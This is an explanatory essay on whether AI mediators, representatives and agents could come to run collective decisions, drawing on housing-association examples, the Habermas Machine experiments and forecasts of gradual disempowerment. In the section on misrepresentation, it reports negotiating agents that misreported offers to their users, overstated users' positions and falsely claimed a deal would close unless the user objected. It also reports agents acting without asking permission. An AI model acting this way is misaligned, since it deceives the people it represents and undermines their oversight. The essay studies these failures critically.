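# Could AI systems come to run human coordination? The evidence from mediators, representatives and groups of agents

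## What it would mean for AI to run coordination

Coordination means getting people whose choices affect one another to act in ways that fit together. People coordinate by talking, bargaining, voting and appointing others to act for them. Large language models, AI systems that produce text in reply to text, now draft statements for groups to endorse, advise on votes and negotiate for people who aren't present. Some researchers expect such systems to become central to collective decisions, and others doubt it. Judging that expectation requires distinguishing systems that help people decide from systems that in effect decide for them.

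A block of sixty flats might have a repair fund of $300,000. A new roof would cost $220,000, a new lift $190,000 and new water pipes $150,000, so the fund can pay for only one of them. The owners elect a board, the board calls a meeting, and the owners vote. Decisions like this are common and can be expensive. STL.News' *HOA Special Assessments Are Becoming a Buyer Risk* (2026) cites an estimate of about 373,000 community associations in the United States, with 78.1 million residents. It also describes a 499-unit development in Torrance, California, where owners faced a repair charge of more than $49,000 per unit.

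AI could enter at almost any stage. A model could summarise the surveyor's report, collect the owners' views, draft a plan, speak for owners who can't attend, negotiate with roofers or release the money. AI could also be used at many stages of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss a policy. *Agora* (2026) cites McKinney's list of eleven possible uses, from setting the agenda to writing the final statement. At least one vendor already has a product for housing associations. Kaloop (2026) announced tests of AI agents with Florida boards, along with software that can instantly approve applications against preset criteria. This is a press release, so it is evidence of what the company offers, not of how boards use it.

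### Deliberation, bargaining and aggregation

Some coordination needs no meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who must synchronise their strokes to move and do so without explicit agreement. Neighbours who all keep quiet after eleven at night coordinate in much the same way. The repair fund is harder because the owners want different things, so they will probably need three further activities.

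Deliberation is an exchange of reasons before a decision, in which participants may change their views. An owner who tells her neighbours that the lift failed its last inspection is deliberating, because this may change what they think the block needs.

Bargaining is an exchange of offers between parties who each want something from the other and can each refuse. A ground-floor owner who never uses the lift might promise to vote for it if the upper floors pay its running costs. His offer changes what the others get if they agree with him, but gives them no reason to think the lift is urgent. What each side would have if the talks failed limits what it will accept. In practice, people mix bargaining with deliberation, and some definitions of deliberation allow negotiation and self-interest, as List (2017) points out in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*.

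Aggregation turns many individual opinions or rankings into one collective result, using a procedure called an aggregation rule. List treats the rule as a function that takes individual votes and returns a decision. Given the votes (roof, roof, lift), majority rule returns "roof", while a rule that demands unanimity returns no decision. The choice of rule can itself settle the outcome, since with three options majorities can prefer the roof to the lift, the lift to the pipes and the pipes to the roof, so no option beats both of the others.

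List thinks it is unrealistic to expect that enough deliberation would make a vote unnecessary, and the evidence he reviews supports him. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers interview between 130 and 350 randomly chosen people, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue for a weekend and then ask the same questions again. Opinions tend to move and participants become better informed, but they don't normally end up unanimous. So a realistic procedure is to talk first and vote afterwards. An AI system could influence either stage, and one that only helps with the talking may still shape what people vote for.

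### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Programmers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that lets it do more.

- Instructions are text that the software places in front of the model at every step, for instance: "You act for the owner of flat 12. She prefers the pipes, would accept the roof and can pay at most $2,000 extra."
- Memory is stored text, such as notes or earlier messages, that the software feeds back in. Without it the model would start each step with no record of the last one.
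- Tools are programs that the model can trigger by writing a request in an agreed format. The software recognises the request, searches the minutes or sends the email, and returns the result to the model as more text.
- Messages to other agents work the same way: what one model writes becomes part of what another model reads.

The software repeats this cycle until the task ends or a limit stops it. The result is an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without needing approval for each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

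How far an agent acts alone is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes this from what the agent is able to do. Software that can only run a calculator has high autonomy if it is designed to run all day unsupervised, while a much more capable agent has low autonomy if it must check with its user before every action.

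*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows the parts working together. Two agents negotiate, for example over the price of a used car. At each turn, an agent can make a proposal, accept the current one or, if its user is present, consult the user over a private channel. The agent receives a written description of what the user wants if the user is absent, and otherwise has to ask. The agent sees both the negotiation and the private channel, but the user sees only the private channel and so relies on the agent to report the other side's offers.

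### Five roles, and who has the final say

An AI system can occupy at least five positions in a collective decision. They run here from the least influence to the most.

1. An adviser informs or recommends, and someone else decides. The board asks which repair is most urgent, the system answers "the pipes", and the board does as it likes. The final say stays with the board.
2. An AI mediator helps people who take part themselves to reach a shared position. It might read sixty owners' comments and draft a consensus statement, meaning a text for the whole group to endorse. The owners can vote the draft down, so the final say is theirs, although the mediator's wording determines what they are voting on.
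3. An AI representative takes part in place of an absent principal. *Habermolt* (2026) draws the line between this role and mediation: the person supplies her own input, the agent acts while she is away, and she can later inspect and correct what it said in her name. Who has the final say depends on the agent's mandate, the record of what it may do and where its authority ends. If the owner of flat 12 reserved the right to confirm, she decides. Otherwise her agent's vote counts while she is at work, much as under proxy voting, to which *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) compares the role.
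4. An intermediary stands between parties and handles what they won't tell each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* describes negotiators who would lose face by offering a compromise and so confide it to an AI system instead. If there is room for a deal, the negotiation can succeed; if there isn't, the system erases the secrets. Each side can still refuse a deal. Neither can easily check a report that no deal was possible.
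5. A decider produces decisions that take effect without anyone's approval. The system picks the roofer and pays the deposit. It has the final say within whatever limits people set for it. Kaloop's instant approvals, as the company describes them, would be a narrow case, because people choose the criteria and the software applies them.

The order is rough. An intermediary ranks above a representative because it sees both sides' limits and affects which deals anyone hears about, while a representative such as the agent for flat 12 controls one vote in sixty. But an adviser whom the board always follows matters more than a decider that approves paint colours. The labels can also be confused with those in other schemes. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Another scale, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026),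 uses "consultant" for the AI.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the AI's role changes the result even when the model stays the same. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips whose value to each player was private. Everyone played one game with an Advisor that suggested moves, one with a Coach that commented on the player's own ideas and one with a Delegate that could act for the player. Participants liked the Advisor best (44%, against 19% for the Delegate), but only access to the Delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. The AI's proposals created more joint value than people's own proposals in every version, but people changed or ignored the AI's proposals when they had the Advisor or the Coach.

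This may be an argument for giving up the final say in that game, where the experimenters had assigned each chip a value and could tell that people were overriding good proposals. But nobody has assigned a value to a working lift for an eighty-year-old owner on the fifth floor, so her override may give the system information it lacked.

### Three tests of whether a system runs a decision

Since the role alone doesn't settle how much a system matters, it helps to ask three further questions about any real case.

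One measure of whether AI runs coordination is the share of decisions that pass through it. An apartment block whose residents once asked a chatbot to compare two roofing quotes relies on AI less than one that has sent every contract through the same software for five years. The share should count money as well as the number of decisions, because one new roof matters more than a hundred approvals of window boxes. Kaloop said it expected to load 5,000 Florida associations onto its platform by the end of 2026, which would be about 1.3% of the national total, but that figure doesn't measure the share of decisions, because an association can be on a platform and still make all its important decisions in a meeting room.

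A right to reject the output may be worth very little if using it takes too much money, time or attention. Suppose the board may turn down the recommended roofer, but only by paying for a second survey within ten days. Most volunteer boards won't do that. Reviewing recommendations also takes attention, and Feng and colleagues warn of meaningless rubber-stamping by users whose only job is to approve. It also matters whether people can reject one decision or only the whole system. At the highest of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch, and a board that has to shut down all its maintenance software to stop one payment will hesitate. A low rejection rate is ambiguous by itself, since it could mean that the recommendations were good or that refusing them was too difficult.

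When few people vote, the outcome can depend on what happens if nobody objects. If all sixty owners vote, thirty opponents can block a plan that needs thirty-one votes in favour, and thirty can also block a plan that goes ahead unless thirty owners object by Friday. But most owners don't vote, so the second rule lets whoever wrote the plan decide. Pan and colleagues required a user who was present to consent before any deal could close, so silence counted as refusal. In one of their runs, the agent nevertheless announced that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes. The game had no time limit and the agent couldn't change the consent rule, but a user who believed the message would have acted as though the rule had changed.

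A system can meet these tests to different degrees. It would most clearly be running decisions if it handled most of them, people couldn't refuse it without serious loss, and its output took effect unless someone intervened. An adviser with no formal authority could meet all three conditions.

### How an agent can misrepresent its principal without intending to

The second test works only if people know what they are accepting or rejecting. When an agent represents them, they may not know this, even if the agent isn't scheming.

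Part of the trouble is that people's instructions may not convey their preferences well. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), about three-quarters of subjects conveyed their preferences to an AI agent at least as well through their past choices as by stating them. Many still delegated to the agent that matched their preferences less well. A person can honestly describe what she wants and still get an agent that votes differently from how she would have.

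It is also unclear what faithful representation requires. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts a delegate, which does what its principal says, with a trustee, which does what it believes is in the principal's interest. Suppose the owner of flat 12 opposes the lift, but her agent calculates that it would raise the value of her flat. A delegate would vote no, while a trustee would vote yes. Unless she specified in the mandate which kind of agent she wanted, either vote could misrepresent her.

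An agent could resolve many such doubts by asking, but current models ask less often during a task. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which the right response might be to act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Every model stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out the task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. Equivalent rewordings of the same question changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points. The models followed explicit rules almost perfectly, which suggests that a precise mandate would help. Simply telling agents to ask more can lead to unnecessary questions, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts needless requests for confirmation as a failure, along with acting without permission.

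Agents can also distort what they pass between their user and the other side. Across seven games and eight models, Pan and colleagues found that agents with a user present misreported the negotiation to that user in about 13% of runs, for example by giving a wrong figure for the other side's offer. They also overstated how firm their users' positions were. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Agents did this in 17.35% of runs with a user present, compared with 2.92% without one.

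These errors had essentially no correlation with how much the agent's side earned, so Pan and colleagues regard the misreporting as a malfunction, not a tactic. That seems the better reading, though a lack of profit can't prove a lack of intent, and they don't claim to know the cause. The model may simply write a plausible summary of a long exchange, with no part of the software checking it against the record. Some misconduct towards the user occurred in 50% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test, and in 1.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra. The users were simulated and another model judged the transcripts, so these rates may not hold for real users. But any user who sees only the private channel can consent to a deal because of a false report, while still appearing to have the final say.

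## Why some expect coordination to pass to AI, and why others doubt it

Several of the writers who expect coordination to pass to AI concede that today's agents are unreliable. Some agents misreport a negotiation to their own users in about one run out of eight, which makes them seem like poor candidates to run other people's affairs. These writers base their case on three pressures that they think will outlast the unreliability: reaching agreements takes substantial resources, people have little attention to spare, and institutions compete. Any one of these pressures could be strong while the others are weak, and each is a reason to expect AI to take over in different places.

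### Deals that cost more than they are worth

Suppose two neighbours could gain $10 between them by sharing a parking space, one using it by day and the other by night. Finding each other, agreeing on the hours and writing down the terms would take time worth $15. They would lose $5, so they don't make the deal and probably never learn it was possible. If AI agents could do the same work for $0.50, the neighbours would come out $9.50 ahead.

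Economists call the $15 a transaction cost. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such costs do much to shape organisations, including what a firm does itself and what it buys from others. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) apply his idea to AI agents in *The Coasean Singularity?*, arguing roughly as follows.

1. Many agreements would benefit everyone involved but cost more to reach than they are worth.
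2. Much of that cost is human labour: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them.
3. Agents will be able to do this labour at very low marginal cost.
4. People want the result, not the pleasure of watching an agent compare prices. So they will switch if an agent does the job better, or does it slightly worse for far less effort.

If all four premises hold, agents take over existing negotiations, and people also attempt deals they would otherwise have skipped. Shahidi and colleagues think these new deals may matter more. They expect agents to be adopted first where people already pay human intermediaries, as in property and recruitment.

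The number of possible deals grows much faster than the number of people. Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 possible pairs. If checking a pair costs as much as making a deal, then checking them all at $15 each would cost nearly $7.5 million, more than the deals would be worth even if every pair could make one worth $10. At $0.50 each, the search would cost about $250,000 and would pay off only if more than one pair in twenty could make such a deal. That seems a high share for strangers, so the cost of checking may have to fall well below $0.50, or agents will need a way to skip pairs that are unlikely to have a deal.

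Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools that might make coordination easier. In its version of automated negotiation, each person tells their own agent what they want. The agents talk through a neutral mediator, which looks for deals that all sides would like, and they return with a proposal and an explanation of the trade-offs. Other tools would introduce people who could help each other, settle disputes cheaply or check that a party is keeping its promises. These are design sketches, and Forethought accepts that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today. It also warns that the same tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup.

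Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, goes further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He builds on another of Coase's arguments, that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without regulation. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks that enter the street. A delivery firm's agent then either pays the residents or chooses another route. Ten thousand people living near a factory could instantly form a bloc and set a collective price for extra emissions. Krier thinks this would work better than a blanket rule, because no planner can know how much each household minds the fumes.

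### Cheap talk between people who disagree

Easier negotiation helps people find deals that both sides already have reason to want. If the seller of a flat won't take less than $300,000 and the buyer can't pay more than $280,000, agents may find this out in a second instead of a month, but there will still be no sale.

Even when a deal exists, each side can gain by hiding its limit. Suppose the seller would accept $280,000, the buyer would pay $300,000, and a mediator splits the difference between whatever they report. Honest reports give a price of $290,000. A seller who claims to need $290,000 gets $295,000 instead. But if the buyer also understates his limit, reporting $285,000, the mediator finds no overlap and the sale fails, even though both sides would have gained from it. Forethought acknowledges that, because of impossibility theorems, any mediator that still reaches many of the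 good deals leaves some incentive to lie, but it hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile.

Holdouts are a larger version of the same problem. A developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street can face one who demands a fortune. Krier suggests that owners privately enter the least they would accept, and that software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with a common price. This is meant to discourage owners from overstating their minimums, since doing so would risk the sale without raising their payout. But if everyone must agree, the common price has to meet the highest minimum, so the owner who holds it can raise her payout by overstating it. Krier also proposes taxing owners on the values they claim. That would discourage exaggeration, but it requires an authority that can tax people who don't want to join.

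Bargaining also has to start from rights that someone else has assigned. Whether the truck's owner pays the family or the family pays the owner depends on whether residents have a right to clean air. Krier accepts that assigning these rights is a political choice that affects who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply just because he needs cash. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* points out that Coase's theorem alone doesn't address whether the distribution is fair.

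The record of Team Mirai, a Japanese political party founded in 2025, fits this objection. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), a write-up of a workshop in Seoul, says the party's chatbot interviews citizens about problems and drafts policy proposals. If enough people back a proposal, the party's lawmakers may submit it. The party won eleven lower-house seats in February 2026, but many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, such as extending HPV vaccination to men. It takes no position on divisive issues and puts them to a direct vote, acting only if there is consensus. AI has made it easier for the party to produce proposals, but the party hasn't used it to settle questions on which people want opposing things.

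Reducing the effort that coordination takes can also do damage. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. Each applicant gains from sending more tailored letters, but employers then have to screen many more letters. A tailored letter also used to show that the applicant was serious, because it took an evening to write.

The cost argument therefore predicts many small agreements that nobody would previously have attempted, mostly between people whose interests overlap and whose preferences are easy to state. The argument would be weaker if agents mainly made deals that people would have made anyway, or if extra screening and checking cancelled out the gains. It gives little reason to expect AI to settle a dispute between residents of a block of flats over which of three repairs to buy.

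### Too many decisions to follow

The owner of flat 12 is also an employee, a patient, a saver and a voter. If 200 decisions a year affected her and each took two hours to understand, she would need 400 hours, or ten full working weeks. Paying her wouldn't solve this, because her time would still be limited.

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that has surveyed thousands of people across 70 countries, argues that familiar institutions are partly ways of coping with people's limited attention. Hierarchies spare people from having to think about everything, and voting lets large groups decide without much attention from each member. AI agents can work continuously and on many matters at once, so they don't share this limit. The project therefore argues that each person could have an agent to represent them on whatever affects them. Its example is a state law to phase out petrol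 cars. Each citizen's agent would estimate how the law would affect their family's finances and the local air, and legislators would learn on what conditions people would accept it.

The attention argument also assumes that the agent knows what its principal would want, which is much less secure. Shahidi and colleagues observe that someone selling a house mainly trades price against speed, while someone buying one may care about dozens of things at once, so a buyer's agent has more chances to go wrong. This is a problem for the argument because the decisions that take longest to understand tend to involve many considerations, and an agent is most likely to misread its principal on those. The Collective Intelligence Project recognises the difficulty and adds that small misreadings can compound when millions of agents react to one another. However, it also supposes that agents can exchange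 perfect information, which is hard to accept given how often agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment garbled a simple offer.

People may also enjoy taking part and not want software to do it for them. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) raised this counterpoint themselves when they presented *The Coasean Singularity?* as a talk, calling it "transaction costs as consumption" and citing Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes.

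People's enjoyment of coordinating is probably a weaker reason to doubt that AI will take it over than the way discussion changes their minds. Participants at the Seoul workshop heard that citizens' assemblies work because people reflect, listen and change their minds. On that view, AI helps more by improving the process than by simulating a larger crowd. An agent that knows only the opinions a person held before a discussion can't report what she would have thought after listening to an elderly neighbour.

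An AI might be able to guess how deliberation would change people's views. The Collective Intelligence Project plans to test whether models can predict how a demographic group's poll answers shift after its members deliberate. Success would weaken the objection somewhat, although predicting a group's shift is easier than predicting one person's, and even a good prediction wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to make up her own mind. But many people skip meetings that are open to them, so they place only limited value on taking part.

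If the attention argument is right, representative agents should spread first to frequent, low-stakes decisions with poor turnout, while people keep attending the few meetings they care about. Researchers could test this with systems such as Habermolt, which send agents into discussions in their users' place. They could measure how often users read and correct what their agents said, and whether the agents' positions match those the same users reach after holding their own discussion.

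### When everyone has an agent

So far each argument has started from one person and one helpful agent. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call this single/single delegation and argue that it won't stay that simple. Their labels count people first and AI systems second, so sixty owners sharing one AI mediator is multi/single delegation, and sixty owners with an agent each is multi/multi.

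They expect a powerful system built for one principal to lead to the multi/multi case. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the system's creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have an incentive to sell copies, and rival research groups have one to build their own. Several firms already sell agents to anyone who pays.

Agents that each serve their own principal can still produce a result that no principal wanted. Critch and Krueger cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of the trading algorithms of competing investors. They also give a hopeful example of people managing powerful technology by ordinary political means. In 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Critch and Krueger don't claim to know which precedent is the better guide. The difference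 in speed seems important in comparing them, since 14 years of diplomacy would not help with a crash that unfolds in minutes.

*what are some claims or opinions about multi multi*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, began with a poster who found multi/multi delegation (many people delegating to many AI systems) very hard to think about. Trust, compromise and communication are already difficult when there are many people or many systems but not both. The poster wasn't sure whether researchers should solve those simpler cases and extend the solutions, or start with problems that appear only when there are many of both. Agents might at first use the institutions people already have, by signing contracts, casting proxy votes and answering to boards. Sixty agents would then run into the same problems as sixty owners, including three repair options of which none beats both of the others in a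 vote.

### Institutions that can't afford to wait for people

In the arguments about cost and attention, people hand decisions to AI because it suits them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if it suits nobody in the long run.

1. Firms and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and not only because people vote and choose what to buy.
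2. AI will become a more competitive substitute for people in almost all of this work, including the making of decisions.
3. An institution that insists on close human oversight will then be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.
4. Institutions that resist the pressure will lose out to those that give in.
5. As institutions come to need people less, people will have less influence over them, and a loss of influence in the economy will make it harder to keep influence in politics and culture.

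This could happen without any AI system scheming or anyone abolishing elections. Politicians might go on passing laws while relying on AI for advice on what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law is. In support of the first premise, Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and that states which live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and become more autonomous from them. This is decent evidence that dependence on people matters, but the claim that AI will end that dependence is a forecast.

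The third premise depends on how much the oversight is worth to whoever pays for it. Suppose a maintenance company pays a manager $40 to review each quote that its software writes. If the review catches one $2,000 mistake per hundred quotes, it saves an average of $20 per quote, and the company gains by dropping it. If it catches three, it saves $60, and the company should keep it. As the software improves, the review catches fewer mistakes and looks more wasteful. But the company counts only the mistakes it has to pay for, so it may drop a review that mainly protects tenants even while that review still catches serious errors.

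Law is the obvious reason to doubt that competition will push coordination to AI. If a rule requires a manager to sign every quote, all the companies under it have to comply, so none of them loses business by doing so. Legitimacy also takes time to earn. Forethought argues that automated arbitration is useful only if courts recognise its rulings or the contract enforces itself, and that people will need a lot of confidence in an arbitrator before they agree to be bound by it when the stakes are meaningful. It expects diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business, and notes that commercial incentives affect governments less. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they seem reasonable.

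Kulveit and colleagues reply that oversight rules will probably be stopgaps. The more value people forgo by following a rule, the greater their incentive to get round it, and a country that follows such rules may fall behind one that doesn't. The legal objection is therefore stronger for companies in one country than for rival states. Some institutions hardly compete at all. The owners of the sixty flats can't switch to another board without moving, and a slow board doesn't go bankrupt, so competition alone gives the board little reason to remove people from its decisions.

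On the second premise, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long interruption would give legislatures and courts time to catch up. At the Seoul workshop, someone from the Cooperative AI Foundation asked David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, why his forecast should fare better than Malthus's, which was that population would outrun the food supply. Duvenaud put the odds that things go well at about one in five, a personal estimate, not the output of a model.

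Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates among the possible remedies, because a faithful delegate could argue for a person's interests faster than she could herself. Such delegates could therefore preserve people's influence or replace it, depending largely on whether each person could tell what her delegate was doing.

If the competition argument is right, steps requiring human approval will disappear over time, first where customers can easily leave for a faster rival, and firms that restore those steps will lose business. Firms that kept human approval for years without losing business would count against the argument, as would oversight rules that people obeyed in substance. One experiment or one year of data is weak evidence either way, because the argument is about a trend.

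### A poll of people who work on these tools

The Seoul workshop ended with a poll on Pol.is, an online tool in which people vote on short statements. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, 57 participants cast 1,165 votes on 33 statements. They agreed most widely that most of today's AI tools for cooperation won't survive real political incentives. They disagreed most with a forecast that by 2036 people will gain from letting AI agents decide for them, because people don't know what they want. The published account gives no vote shares, so it is unclear how lopsided either result was.

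The attendees were AI researchers, developers of deliberation tools, democracy practitioners, researchers who study the concentration of power, and staff from leading AI laboratories. They had chosen to attend an event about using AI to strengthen democracy, and were not a representative sample of the public or even of their own professions. Their doubts about existing tools deserve some weight, since several of them build such tools and have reason to hope they work. The poll provides very little evidence about what voters, company boards or housing associations would accept.

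The rejected statement also combines a date, a claim that people will benefit and a reason why they will, so someone could reject it only because they disagreed with the reason. A participant fully convinced by Duvenaud would have rejected it too, since he argues that institutions will push people out of decisions whether or not people benefit.

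## The Habermas Machine: AI as mediator between people

An AI mediator requires less trust than an AI representative, because people still state their own views and vote on the result. The best-known AI mediator is probably the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to write statements that a divided group can endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported experiments on it with 5,734 people in the UK.

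The machine is named after Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), whom Fuchs's *Reason and Communication* calls a towering figure in critical theory. Its designers credit him with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree, though some critics think this misreads him. The designers modelled the machine on a caucus mediator, who talks to each party in private before proposing terms to all of them.

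### From five opinions to one statement

A round covers one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It takes about 15 minutes and usually involves five people.

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts sixteen candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the sixteen drafts.
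4. The software combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule, and keeps the winner. It repeats the procedure to produce several statements. In one of the experiments people saw four, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026).
5. People rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and people rank those too. Finally they choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

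People therefore vote only on drafts that have already won a simulated election, in which the second model predicts how each person would vote. If the model misjudges what someone wants, that person may never see a draft they would have liked.

That model learned from rankings by earlier participants. It gives each draft a score for each person. The difference between two drafts' scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one to the other. If draft A scores s(A) and draft B scores s(B), the probability that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 73%.

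### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Suppose nine people rank three statements. Four rank them X, Y, Z; three rank them Y, Z, X; and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 6 to 3, because the groups of four and two both rank X above Y. Y beats Z by 7 to 2, and Z beats X by 5 to 4. This is a cycle, like the one that could arise among the three repairs.

The Schulze method resolves the cycle by counting chains of victories as well as direct ones. X beats Y and Y beats Z, so there is a chain from X to Z. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, measured by the number of people on the winning side.

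| Comparison | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain the other way |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X to Y: 6 | Y to Z to X: 7, then 5, so 5 |
| X and Z | X to Y to Z: 6, then 7, so 6 | Z to X: 5 |
| Y and Z | Y to Z: 7 | Z to X to Y: 5, then 6, so 5 |

X wins because its chains to both other statements have a strength of 6, while their chains back to X have a strength of only 5. In effect, the method overrides the narrowest majority, which preferred Z to X by 5 to 4.

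The designers chose this method because it keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes sixteen drafts about the same thing. Suppose there were two almost identical versions of X, and the four people who like X best divided evenly between them. If only first choices counted, Y would now win with three votes against two for each version of X. Under the Schulze method, both versions still beat Y by 6 to 3, and one of them wins.

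*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine's simulated election did more than any other component to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues put 439 people into 75 groups of about six and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. Mediators could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no critique stage, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. That figure is a share of comparisons, although *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports it as a share of people. The machine's advantage was modest, and it was over amateurs who had received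 training, not professional mediators.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. But people still endorsed its statements more strongly after a correction for length. Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the groups, judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

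Participants' critiques helped the machine write better statements. In three further cohorts, totaling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into the critiques, so the researchers had 245 other people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. People ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

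The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group in the minority on a question from the percentage in the majority. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average after deliberation. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person switching sides in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The final survey came immediately after the discussions, so the results don't show whether people kept their new views.

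Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement didn't change. This suggests that seeing other people's views isn't enough to reduce division. But these people didn't talk to one another either, so the experiment can't show that the machine works better than a conversation. Opinions converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from having any mediator, human or AI.

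The researchers studied the treatment of minorities using software that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning, and scored how far each text leaned towards "yes" or "no". Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. By this measure, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones, so dissenters seem to have gained some influence by writing critiques. The measure is rough, as the scores explained only about 41% of the variation in the positions people reported. People's own views, however, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

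The voting rule does not guarantee minorities this influence. If five of the nine people rank a statement first, it beats every other statement by at least 5 to 4 and wins, however much the other four dislike it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues for a rule that protects minorities in every possible deliberation by letting any part of a group block statements in proportion to its size. Roughly speaking, a fifth of the group could rule out the fifth of possible statements that it liked least.

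The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears. Agreement within groups rose, as it had before. Some evidence also suggested that different groups moved in the same direction on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the rise in agreement.

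### What has happened since 2024

The researchers collected their data in 2023, and both of the machine's models were versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Newer models would probably write better drafts, but they may not be better at predicting people's rankings. The small model trained on real rankings predicted them better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, though the same comparison might come out differently with the models of 2026.

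Most of the evidence on the Habermas Machine still seems to come from the team that built it. Other researchers have tested a different design, in which the AI joins a live conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and people felt about equally heard. Satisfaction was already so high without the facilitator that there was little room to improve it.

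In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 92 groups had to identify the best candidate from information scattered among their members. Groups brought out more of the information when the AI facilitated the whole group, but were better at making the right choice from the little they knew when it facilitated members individually. The task had a correct answer, so the result may not carry over to a dispute about asylum policy.

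Governments have used AI to summarise public comments, which is a simpler job than mediating between people. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes its use in Engaged California, a state programme that first consulted people on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a contested land-use issue. Neither case tests the Habermas Machine's sequence of predicted votes, real votes and critiques.

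### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to achieve three goals at once: equality, so that everyone's voice counts the same; participation by as many people as possible; and careful deliberation. A national election provides equality and participation, but many voters have thought little about the issues. An online forum lets anyone join and argue, but organised or well-resourced groups can dominate it. A Deliberative Poll gives a few hundred people an equal chance to think and speak, but leaves everyone else out.

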